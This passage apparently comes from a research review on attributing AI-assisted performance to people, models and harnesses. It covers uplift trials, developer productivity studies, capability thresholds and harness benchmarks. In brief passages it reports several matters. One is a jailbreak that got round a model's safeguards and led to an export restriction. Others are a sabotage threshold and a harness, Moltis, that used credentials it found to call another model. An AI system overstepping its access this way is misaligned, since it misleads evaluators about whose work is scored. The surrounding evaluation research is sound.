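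The researchers generated ten images for each prompt to average out chance, and used a neural network to measure how similar each image was to the target. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher (95% confidence interval 0.0104 to 0.0224), or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer but contained about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, which suggests that the extra words added description rather than padding.

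The gain could therefore have come from the better model or from the different prompts. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the change in similarity compared with running DALL-E 2 on its own users' prompts.

| | Drawn by DALL-E 2 | Drawn by DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by DALL-E 2 users | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written by DALL-E 3 users | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

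Giving the old prompts to the new model produced 51% of the gain (0.0084). Jahani and colleagues credit the remaining 49% or so to users changing their prompts.

This even split depends on upgrading the model first. If the prompts change first, they add 0.0020 on the old model, or 12% of the gain, and the new model adds the other 88%. The interaction term is 0.0164 − 0.0084 − 0.0020 = 0.0060, more than a third of the total, because detailed prompts help mainly when the model can follow the details. The Shapley value, which averages the two orders, gives the model about 70% and the prompts about 30%. These alternative shares are rough because the 0.0020 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

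Under the original split, a company that buys the new model while its staff keep using a library of old prompts would get about half the benefit. For a company that keeps the old model and trains its staff to write longer prompts, the relevant estimate is 0.0020, which is a very small benefit.

Replay works cleanly here because the image models had no memory, so each picture depended only on the prompt, the model and chance. The researchers could therefore change the model while keeping the human contribution the same. Comparing average users of the two models would not have kept it the same, because each group had adapted to its own model.

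Even so, the split does not fully separate the person from the model. Although the software had no memory of earlier attempts, participants wrote their later prompts after seeing earlier pictures. DALL-E 3 presumably encouraged longer prompts by responding well to detail, so the changes in users' prompts were partly an effect of the better model. The attempt to switch off GPT-4's prompt rewriting was also imperfect, so a little of the "model" share may be due to GPT-4 rather than DALL-E 3.

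Such hidden software can greatly affect results. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote still did better than people with DALL-E 2, but the rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. GPT-4 often added details that were not in the target image or subtly changed what the person had asked for. Someone who saw only those results would have blamed the users or the image model for a fault in the rewriting.

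Replay works much less well for long conversations. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for three essay plans and then writes "use the second one, but drop the part about taxes". A different model may have put taxes in the first plan or left them out, so the saved reply might no longer make sense. Researchers can replay only the opening message, but that leaves out everything the user did afterwards. They can also give the new model the whole earlier conversation and ask for the next answer, but that answer builds on the old model's work. A simulated user could respond to the new model's actual plans, but that replaces the person whose contribution the researchers wanted to hold constant.

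### What users believe they contributed

For conversations, researchers can instead trace where the ideas came from. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) describes CoTrace, a system that breaks a task into small, checkable requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch" in a travel plan. A language model then looks for the messages in which each requirement first appeared or changed. It also looks for indirect influence, such as when an AI draft prompts the user to ask for something new. CoTrace adds up the influence scores separately for shaping the goals and for doing the work.

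In 638 real conversations about programming, data analysis, writing and planning, people did 75 to 89% of the shaping by this measure, and the models did 96 to 99% of the execution. The models had more influence on small requirements than on the overall aim.

Kim and colleagues then asked ten people to plan a trip with a language model and rate their own and the model's contributions from 1 to 5. After seeing CoTrace's analysis of their conversation, participants lowered the rating of their own part in carrying out the work by an average of 1.8 points and raised the model's by 0.5. Their average rating of their own part in shaping the goals rose by only 0.2, and they still thought they had set the direction. One said that they agreed with the final plan but had not made "the micro decisions".

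The change suggests that people had claimed too much of the execution, but the sample was only ten frequent AI users. Some of them may simply have moved their ratings towards the numbers on the screen, a possibility that Kim and colleagues raise. Researchers could test this by showing some participants an analysis with deliberately altered shares. If those people changed their ratings just as readily, the original change would be weak evidence that the first participants had learned anything about their contribution.

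CoTrace's shares also don't measure the quality of the result. In simulations, the number of requirements in a session had practically no correlation with output quality. The shares depend heavily on how the user behaves. When Kim and colleagues told a simulated user to be vague, the assistant's share of the requirements rose from 31% to 70%. A high assistant share may therefore mean that the model added requirements on its own initiative or that the user's vague instructions required it to fill them in.

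People who agree about what the user and the model each contributed may still disagree about how much credit the user deserves. Kim and colleagues gave two graduate students records of how other students had used a chatbot for an assignment. The two graders saw broadly similar patterns of use, but their scores for one student were 0 and 100.

When people judge how much each party caused a result, they also consider more than how much the result depended on that party. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had people read stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, readers rated the user's causal role at 82 out of 100 and the AI's at 62. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the user at 51 and the AI at 80. In the first story,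 readers gave the user a larger causal role even though they did not think the loss depended more on the user than on the AI. When the roles were reversed, readers gave the human a larger causal role than they had given the AI for the same action. These ratings concern harm, so they may be a poor guide to how people would divide praise for a good essay.

Expectations about AI may affect such judgements too. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used item response theory to estimate what people believe about AI instead of what AI can do. People expected AI to perform better on average than other humans, and to vary less across kinds of problem. A user who believes this may be slow to notice where the model is weak.

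To test whether people overrate themselves, researchers need a correct answer to compare their beliefs with. Someone who scores 14 out of 20 with a chatbot but thinks they scored 17 has overrated the joint performance. If they also think they would have scored 12 alone, but similar people without the chatbot average 8, they have probably taken credit for some of its work. These errors are separate, because a person can know the joint score exactly and still be wrong about how much of it they owe to the model. CoTrace's ratings can't measure either error because they cover contribution rather than a score.

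### Taking the AI away

A similar mistake is to treat a better joint result as evidence that the person has learned something. A student who solves equations with a chatbot may be learning algebra, learning how to use the chatbot, or only copying. Riedl and Weidmann distinguish the skill of working alone, θ, from the skill of working with AI, κ. A rise in κ improves the student's score with the chatbot without changing θ.

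The order of the tests also matters. In ChatBench, participants answered their questions alone before they used the chatbot, so their solo scores don't measure what they learned from it. A study of learning needs a solo test afterwards, with new questions, and a control group that practised without AI. Suppose students with a chatbot average 85 in practice and 50 on the later test, while those without it average 60 and 58. The chatbot raised practice scores by 25 points but lowered scores on the later test by 8, and a researcher who measured only practice would report only the gain.

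Shao and colleagues conclude from their surveys that hands-on work with agents can improve workers' AI literacy. But the surveys mainly recorded attitudes, such as trust in agents and comfort with delegating to them. Trust rose by 1.03 points among workers in the lower half of the skill ratings and by 0.16 in the upper half, so the workers who were getting less out of the agents gained more confidence in them. The study had no control group, so some of that change might have happened anyway. To find out whether the experience made workers more skilled, an employer would need to retest them on comparable tasks, with an agent to measure their skill at using it and without one to measure what they can do themselves.

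## Trials of how much AI adds to what people can already do

An uplift trial measures what a model adds to what people can achieve by other means. Researchers randomly assign similar people to two groups. Both groups can use the internet and other ordinary tools, but only one also gets the model. If the control group had no internet, the researchers would credit the model with information people could have found through a search engine. Uplift depends on the model, the kind of person using it, the task and the available alternatives, so it is an interaction-level quantity.

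A model's standalone score poorly predicts its uplift. Suppose a job has two parts, making a plan and carrying it out by hand, and people with a model always follow its plan.

| | Plan right without the model | Plan right with the model | Handwork right | Job done without the model | Job done with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners with a strong model | 90% | 99% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
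| Technicians with a weaker model | 10% | 50% | 80% | 8% | 40% |

The strong model would score 99% on a written test of planning but adds only half a point, because the beginners could already find good plans and usually fail at the manual work. The weaker model would score 50% on the written test and 0 on the whole job, because it can't do manual work, yet it adds 32 points. Uplift can also be negative, as when the British adults named a relevant illness less often with a chatbot than with their usual sources.

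### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of hands-on laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble part of a process with potential for misuse, and had to find methods without human guidance.

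The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The models ran without safety classifiers (programs that screen out dangerous requests), so they can't explain the result. The staff who marked the work did not know which participants had used a model.

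The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that the models raised success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The model group also appeared to make more partial progress. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the completion rate was higher in the model group for 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent evidence, since anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones.

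### What 153 people can rule out

Hong and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a rise in completion from 18.8% to 40.4%. The tasks were much harder than they expected, which reduced the trial's *power*, its chance of detecting a real effect. The trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance if they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

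The trial rules out a large absolute gain in these conditions, but not the possibility that the models doubled a novice's small chance of finishing. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% interval from about 10 percentage points worse with the models to about 7 points better, which excludes the gain of nearly 22 points the researchers had planned for. That gain would have multiplied the chance of finishing by 2.15, and the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62, so a relative increase of that size remains possible.

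The completion rates also don't measure how many novices could carry out a whole project, because participants did not have to obtain equipment or materials, or combine the separate tasks.

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, and they suggest two reasons why those scores did not lead to more success. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. Novices may also have failed to get the models to do all they could, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis. However, on the one task where the researchers could check, people who used the models more did no better.

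Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it does not measure what models released in 2026 add. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. People with more practice, or with software built for the work, might get more help from the same models.

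### Developers who thought they were faster

Speed is easier to measure than success at a task nearly everyone fails. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured how AI affected the speed of 16 experienced open-source developers. The 2025 paper on the trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, stresses that the developers worked on real tasks in projects they knew well. They described each task before a random draw decided whether they could use AI for it, so they could not pick easier tasks for the AI.

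Expert developers working on familiar code took 19% longer to complete tasks with early-2025 AI tools (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR (2026). The developers thought AI had made them faster. In a later report, METR (2026) says they overestimated its effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, which implies they thought it had saved them about a fifth of the time. The measured slowdown is weak evidence about beginners, unfamiliar code or later tools.

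METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the original developers' tasks took 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers' tasks took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably contributed.

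If AI halves the time for four of a developer's ten equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other six, it saves 20% of the developer's time overall. But if the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial measures no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier. This problem gets worse as tools improve, because the people who benefit most are the least willing to join a control group.

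Surveys don't need a control group, but they measure what people believe about their gains. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard quickly. The dashboard would have taken much longer to build by hand, but it may not matter much to the project.

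Both survey figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

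### More code, few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked several outcomes for each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised.

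| Outcome | Amount compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions of the software) | 1.3 times |

The gain is 180% if measured in commits but 30% if measured in releases. Across four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

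Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by *weak links*. AI can write much more code, but people still have to review it and prepare releases. In their mathematical model, each stage combines the previous stage's output, *X*, with human effort, *H*. If the two have equal weight, which is a simplification for illustration, the formula is:

output = (½*X*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*H*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

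The value of ρ comes from the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If *X* and *H* both start at 1 and AI triples *X*, output rises by about 24%. Even unlimited AI-written code would raise it by only 26%, because the same people still have to do the rest.

AI's contribution therefore depends on the people around it. A firm that hires more reviewers might get more releases from the same AI-written code.

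These estimates are less reliable than those of a randomised trial because developers may adopt AI tools just as they start a busy project, which would inflate the apparent effect. Demirer and colleagues tried to address this by matching developers on their earlier activity and running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, but these steps don't fully rule it out. They also could not observe software that companies use only internally, and had little direct evidence of quality.

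Counting how much of the text a model wrote can also inflate the credit it gets. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analyzes more than 30 million GitHub commits and estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, but that this has increased quarterly output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%. AI may write a function that a person would otherwise have written, so its share of the code can be far larger than the amount it adds.

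### How companies word their danger thresholds

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers both what a system might "help someone do" and what it might "do on its own". OpenAI still called it the foundation of its approach in a May 2026 post. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July also contains both kinds of threshold.

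| Threshold | Key phrase | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: known biological or chemical threats | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | A comparison of novices with and without the model |
| OpenAI: the most serious biological threats, by one of two routes | "without human intervention" | Runs with tools and equipment in which nobody helps |
| OpenAI: the most serious cyber threats, by one of two routes | "tool-augmented model" acting without human intervention | Unaided runs against realistic, well-defended systems |
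| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | "significantly help" people with basic technical training | A comparison of such people with and without the model |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | A comparison of skilled teams that have the model with teams that have a leading specialist |

In practice, assessors would test safe substitutes for the dangerous tasks, and then have to argue that success on the substitute carries over.

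The thresholds about help concern what people can do with a model, so a high benchmark score alone can't show that they have been met. The laboratory trial provides the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't define "meaningful" or "significantly" with a number. A trial that can't rule out a doubling may therefore not settle whether a threshold has been met.

Measuring how much AI helps also requires a baseline. OpenAI compares novices' results with what they could do using the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed baseline makes it easier to notice small gains that add up. If five generations of models each raised the success rate by a fifth over the last, no single gain would look dramatic, but together they would raise it to about 2.5 times its original level.

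The phrase "without human intervention" rules out help from people but not from software. A successful run would show what the model can do with that software, but only if the record confirms that nobody chose the target midway, repaired the software or selected the best attempt. A failed run is weaker evidence, because the model might succeed with a different harness.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which concerns what AI can do without them. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. To assess the second, evaluators would have to separate the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant the rate of progress in AI capabilities,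 and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be the same thing. The gap between commits and releases illustrates the difference. A laboratory's figure for how much of its code AI writes would not by itself show that either condition was met.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that might sabotage the organisation using them. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have "extensive access to sensitive assets". The same model could therefore cross the threshold in one organisation and not in another.

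Google DeepMind attributes capability to the model more directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* defined critical levels as the "minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, refer to "models or systems". They also describe a level for manipulation, where a model could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour over the course of their interactions with it. Evidence for that level has to include how people respond, however the definition is worded. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, Flynn, King and Dragan consider both misuse by people and models acting without human direction, so tests of people using the model would cover only part of the risk.

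### Restricting a model for what a system did

In June 2026, a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers, and the government lifted the directive on 30 June after its researchers tested the safeguards. Anthropic understood the cause of the directive to be a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

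Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* that this restriction wrongly credited the model alone for a finding that concerned a model, a prompt and a task together, and that nobody had an agreed way to measure what the jailbreak added to what people could already do. In their own test, a very small model found all the planted flaws in a program when it ran inside specially built software, and almost none without it, so crediting the model with the full score would clearly have been wrong. But they had developed the software on that one program and did not try larger models, so the test can't show how much of a leading model's success comes from the software around it.

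They want whoever assembles the harness to share the duty of assessing what the system can do. European Union rules have no clear category for this party. Under European Commission guidance, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and building a harness takes none.

Yet Riegler and colleagues accept that restrictions are necessary. They argue that a developer's tests show only what its own prompts and harness brought out, and that someone else may get more from the same model, which makes restricting it "a rational hedge". OpenAI was similarly cautious in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), where it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

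A cautious assessor can decide whether to release a model without first dividing the credit. If a harmful result requires that particular model, withholding it prevents the whole result, even if other people built most of the system. The laboratory tests, for example, required both the model and the technician. The assessor is therefore right to count everything the model enables.

The argument is weaker if another model can do the same thing. Riegler and colleagues point out that within weeks of Anthropic announcing a restricted model, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, found another developer's model about as capable on its cyber tests. They conclude that restrictions cause some delay but do not contain the general capability. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, on which a finding scores zero if a public tool can produce an equivalent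 result in a reasonable time, with an equivalent harness and no extra expert help.

Defenders of restrictions can argue that keeping the strongest models from attackers still helps, because most attackers lack the expertise to build an effective harness. Riegler and colleagues agree for the typical attacker, but not for the well-resourced groups that policy is mainly meant to stop. Once someone publishes a good harness, less skilled attackers can use it too.

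Counting everything a model enables works for release decisions because it estimates what would happen without the model. This evidence can justify restricting a model even though it doesn't show what the model can do alone.

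## Controlled tests of one model in different harnesses

Riegler and colleagues learned how much their small model's performance depended on its special software by also running the model without it. Evaluators can do the same on a larger scale by running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. If a model's score changes between harnesses, the cause is either the harness or chance.

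### One task, step by step

A harness builds the model's context, carries out its actions and controls when the run stops. In one task that Wang and colleagues used, a patient with ulcerative colitis, an inflammatory bowel disease, arrives in hospital with frequent bloody stools. The agent must choose the right severity and risk calculators, find their inputs in the patient's record and write every result to an answer file.

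The harness first assembles the clinician's request, its own standing instructions and a list of tools. If the model replies with a database query, the harness runs it and includes the result in the next context. This repeats until the model stops calling tools or time runs out.

The same model can fail at any of these points in one harness and succeed in another. A harness that accepts tool calls in only one format may reject a sensible request. If the model gives its results in a message but doesn't write the file, some harnesses end the run, while others tell it that the file is missing.

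### Five models in five harnesses

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in Claude Code, Codex, Hermes, OpenClaw and ZeroClaw. Each of the 25 model-harness pairs attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in total. Every run had a one-hour limit, and each model ran on the same local set-up in every harness. The researchers changed only a few of the harnesses' default settings because they wanted the comparison to include each harness's prompts, tools and stopping rules.

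The researchers also traced each harness's network traffic before including it in the study. One candidate, Moltis, had found login credentials on the computer and was using them to get answers from a different model. Without this check, the researchers would have credited the model they were testing with the other model's work.

The table shows how much of the variance in scores went with each source, using the decomposition described earlier.

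| Type of task | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculation | 73% | 5% | 10% | 12% |
| Finding a fact in a long patient history | 47% | 25% | 14% | 13% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Work in hospital web portals | 73% | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Average | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The harness mattered most for the long patient histories. These covered 70 to 100 consultations, too much text for a model to take in at once, so success depended on how the harness let the model search them and what stayed in its context. On the data workflows, differences between runs account for a large share of the variation in scores because success was rare. None of the main model-harness pairs averaged much above 10%, so a few lucky runs could change their ranking.

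No harness was best for every model and task. Hermes led on clinical calculation for three models, Claude Code for one and Codex for another. Most leads were small. In only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type did the leading harness beat the runner-up by clearly more than chance would explain. In both cases, that harness was Claude Code running GPT-OSS-120B.

All five models were small or medium-sized, with 26 to 120 billion parameters, so the percentages may not hold for the strongest models.

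### Missing answers and wrong answers

Much of the difference between harnesses on the calculation and patient-history tasks came from runs that ended without an answer. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced an answer.

To separate the quality of answers from whether a harness delivered one, Wang and colleagues compared scores on only the questions that every harness had answered, since a harness that answers more questions may answer harder ones. In eight of ten combinations of model and task type, those scores differed between harnesses by 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 0.54.

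The marking rule can also miss answers. In 17% of the answered patient-history runs, the answer appeared only in the model's final message and not in the file. Wang and colleagues counted these answers. If they had marked only the files, the scores of one model, Nemotron-3.5-30B-A3B, would have fallen from 0.55–0.71 to 0.20–0.43, making it look much worse at finding facts than it was.

How often a system delivers an answer is a poor measure of how often it is right. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a run ended normally and left output the scoring program could read, whether or not that output was correct. The table gives the results for the model Kimi K2.7 on ClawMark, a set of workflows that continue over several simulated days.

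| Harness | Runs that finished properly | Mean score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 100% | 12 |
| Pi CLI | 99% | 12 |
| OpenCode | 88% | 70 |
| DeepAgents | 53% | 59 |

Kimi finished almost every run in the two harnesses where it did worst. The researchers examined one possible cause, which was that the model's reasoning sometimes included a planned action that the model then did not take. This happened in 40.5% of Pi CLI runs, 6.75% of Codex CLI runs, and no runs in the other two harnesses. But within each harness, the affected runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so they explain very little of the gap.

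### Switching off one mechanism at a time

A comparison of whole harnesses can't tell a developer which part made the difference. Wang and colleagues therefore built a simple harness of their own, MH-Lab, and switched off one of three mechanisms at a time. They tested two models, and the effects were clearest on the web-portal tasks:

| Change to the harness | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
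| None (score) | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| No summaries of earlier steps | −0.39 | −0.17 |
| No running plan | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Tools hidden behind a search command | 0.00 | −0.15 |

Without summaries, the history exceeded the input limit in 67 of Qwen's 72 runs. The effect was this large partly because the researchers had set a low limit of 65,536 tokens so that the summaries would be used. The five commercial and open-source harnesses, with their normal limits, summarised in only 2 to 5% of runs. The drop of 0.39 therefore measures the value of summaries when space is short, and does little to explain why those five harnesses differed.

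Removing the plan made GPT-OSS stop sooner on the web-portal tasks, where its median run fell from 176.5 steps to 63. Qwen's score on these tasks did not change without the plan, but on the calculation tasks, its runs without a usable answer rose from 24 to 47 out of 96.

When the tools were hidden, the models usually found the right one by searching. They then called it by name, but the harness rejected the call because this version required them to go through a separate command. Qwen made this mistake in 95 of 96 calculation runs. It got the same score as before but used three times as many tokens, so someone looking only at the score would have missed the problem.

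Hermes also hides its tools in this way. When the researchers turned that feature off, Qwen's score on 12 web-portal tasks rose from 0.17 to 0.50, so the harness had been hiding an ability Qwen already had. With the same change, GPT-OSS used the browser in all 24 runs instead of three, but it still completed none of the tasks. This doesn't prove that GPT-OSS couldn't do them, because it scored 0.26 on the web-portal tasks in Claude Code.

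### Larger and smaller gaps

Other crossed experiments give very different impressions of how much the harness matters. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In one harness, ReAct, the model alternated between thinking and acting. Another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and a third made the model write a full plan before it acted.

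On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst harness when runs affected by a software defect are excluded, and by 14 points when those runs count as failures. The defect mostly affected the two harnesses with planners, so counting the runs as failures lowers those harnesses' scores because of an unrelated bug. Excluding the runs could inflate the same harnesses' scores if the lost runs were on harder questions.

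The tools differed as well. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two had a search tool and a text editor. Opus did worst in ReAct, so part of the gap may come from the tools rather than how the harnesses organised the work.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) compared seven harnesses on 300 work tasks, such as updating records and preparing reports. On the 274 tasks without images or other media, nine of the ten models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher, out of 100, in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points. In OpenCode, all ten models scored between 59.3 and 71.0. Anyone who tested Qwen only in Goose would have ranked it far below models that it nearly matches in OpenCode.

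*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that the model mattered much more than the harness. The researchers ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model in a common harness, Terminus-2, and in one made by the model's developer. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they estimated a difference of 0.451 between the best and worst models on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 5.2 times the difference of 0.087 between the best and worst harnesses.

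The order of two models can also reverse. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested four models in four harnesses and averaged four attempts at each task. These are their scores for two of the models in two of the harnesses, on 45 software repairs from SWE-bench and on LOCA-Bench, which tests planning with a lot of material to keep track of:

| | Software repairs: Codex CLI | Software repairs: OpenCode | LOCA-Bench: Codex CLI | LOCA-Bench: OpenCode |
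|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36 | 32 | 51 | 31 |
| MiniMax M3 | 31 | 63 | 87 | 21 |

On software repairs, DeepSeek did better than MiniMax in Codex CLI but worse in OpenCode. On LOCA-Bench the results were reversed, so each model did better in two of the four comparisons.

### Why the answers differ

The choice of models strongly affects how much the harness appears to matter relative to the model. Shi and colleagues included the small GPT-5-nano alongside GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, so their models were bound to differ widely. On the patient-history tasks in MedicalHarness, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were included, but 1.45 times as much when only three were. One of the two models left out was GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest at these tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that *Stop Comparing LLM Agents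 Without Disclosing the Harness* gives a ratio of 7.8 for a test of three leading models on software repairs.

The choice of harnesses matters in the same way. Shi and colleagues tested each model in only two, both reasonable choices for it, whereas Yao and colleagues included some that suited particular models badly. Testing more harnesses also tends to widen the gap between the best and worst scores, even when the differences are due only to chance. Suppose all the harnesses are equally good, but each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best and worst of three harnesses would then differ by 3.4 points on average, and the best and worst of seven by 5.4 points. Yao and colleagues ran each combination of task, model and harness only once, so chance could account for much of the smaller gaps they found, though not for Qwen's 39-point gap.

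To check whether the harness that suited each model would also suit it on new tasks, they picked a harness for each model using some of the tasks and tested these choices on the rest. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed the mean score by no more than 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 to 2.7 points. Matching the harness to the model therefore had some value for people who need finished work.

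The shares of variance credited to the model and the harness can change with the task, even when the models and harnesses stay the same. Applying the decomposition to the DeepSeek and MiniMax scores above attributes 29% of the variance to the harness and 23% to the model on software repairs, compared with 72% and 7% on LOCA-Bench. The interaction makes up the rest. These two models and two harnesses are an extreme example, and the shares include some chance variation.

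Small samples add a lot of noise. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in four harnesses on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267. Each score came from only 15 tasks, so this was a difference of four tasks. The researchers say that the noise of a single trial is about as large as the spread. If a model had an 80% chance of success on each of 15 tasks, the difference between two runs of the same set-up would have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a gap of two tasks (0.133) could easily arise by chance.

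These experiments don't settle whether better models depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). Starace had predicted the same, but on the harder GAIA questions, Opus varied more than Anthropic's two smaller models after excluding the runs with the defect. The result also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average in Harness-Bench and a fairly steady mean score, but the share of tasks it completed in full varied by 9 points between harnesses.

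Broken tasks can also make every model look weaker than it is. Shi and colleagues built Harbor-Index, a smaller collection, from the hardest tasks in more than 30 benchmarks. They reviewed these tasks and rejected roughly a third as faulty. In four of the rejected tasks, the scoring program waited for events that the test software never triggered, so the run timed out whatever the agent did. On the 82 tasks they kept, the best model-harness pair, GPT-5.5 in Codex, succeeded 28.0% of the time.

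### Three levels of control

A harness can take over so much of a task that changing the model makes no difference. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found this in ComtradeBench, a benchmark that asks an agent to collect trade records from a simulated data service. The service returns the records in pages, with occasional errors, duplicates and rows of totals that don't belong in the answer. The researchers distinguish three levels of control:

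| Level | What the harness does | What is left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries after errors, fetches every page, removes duplicates and totals, submits the records | Filling in a template, for example with the query to run |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Whether to retry or skip after an error |
| L2 | Passes the model's tool calls to the service | Every decision, including writing out and submitting the records |

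The benchmark's published leaderboard used L0. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, scored 97.5 out of 100, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. Two models of very different sizes, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B, received the same score on every run.

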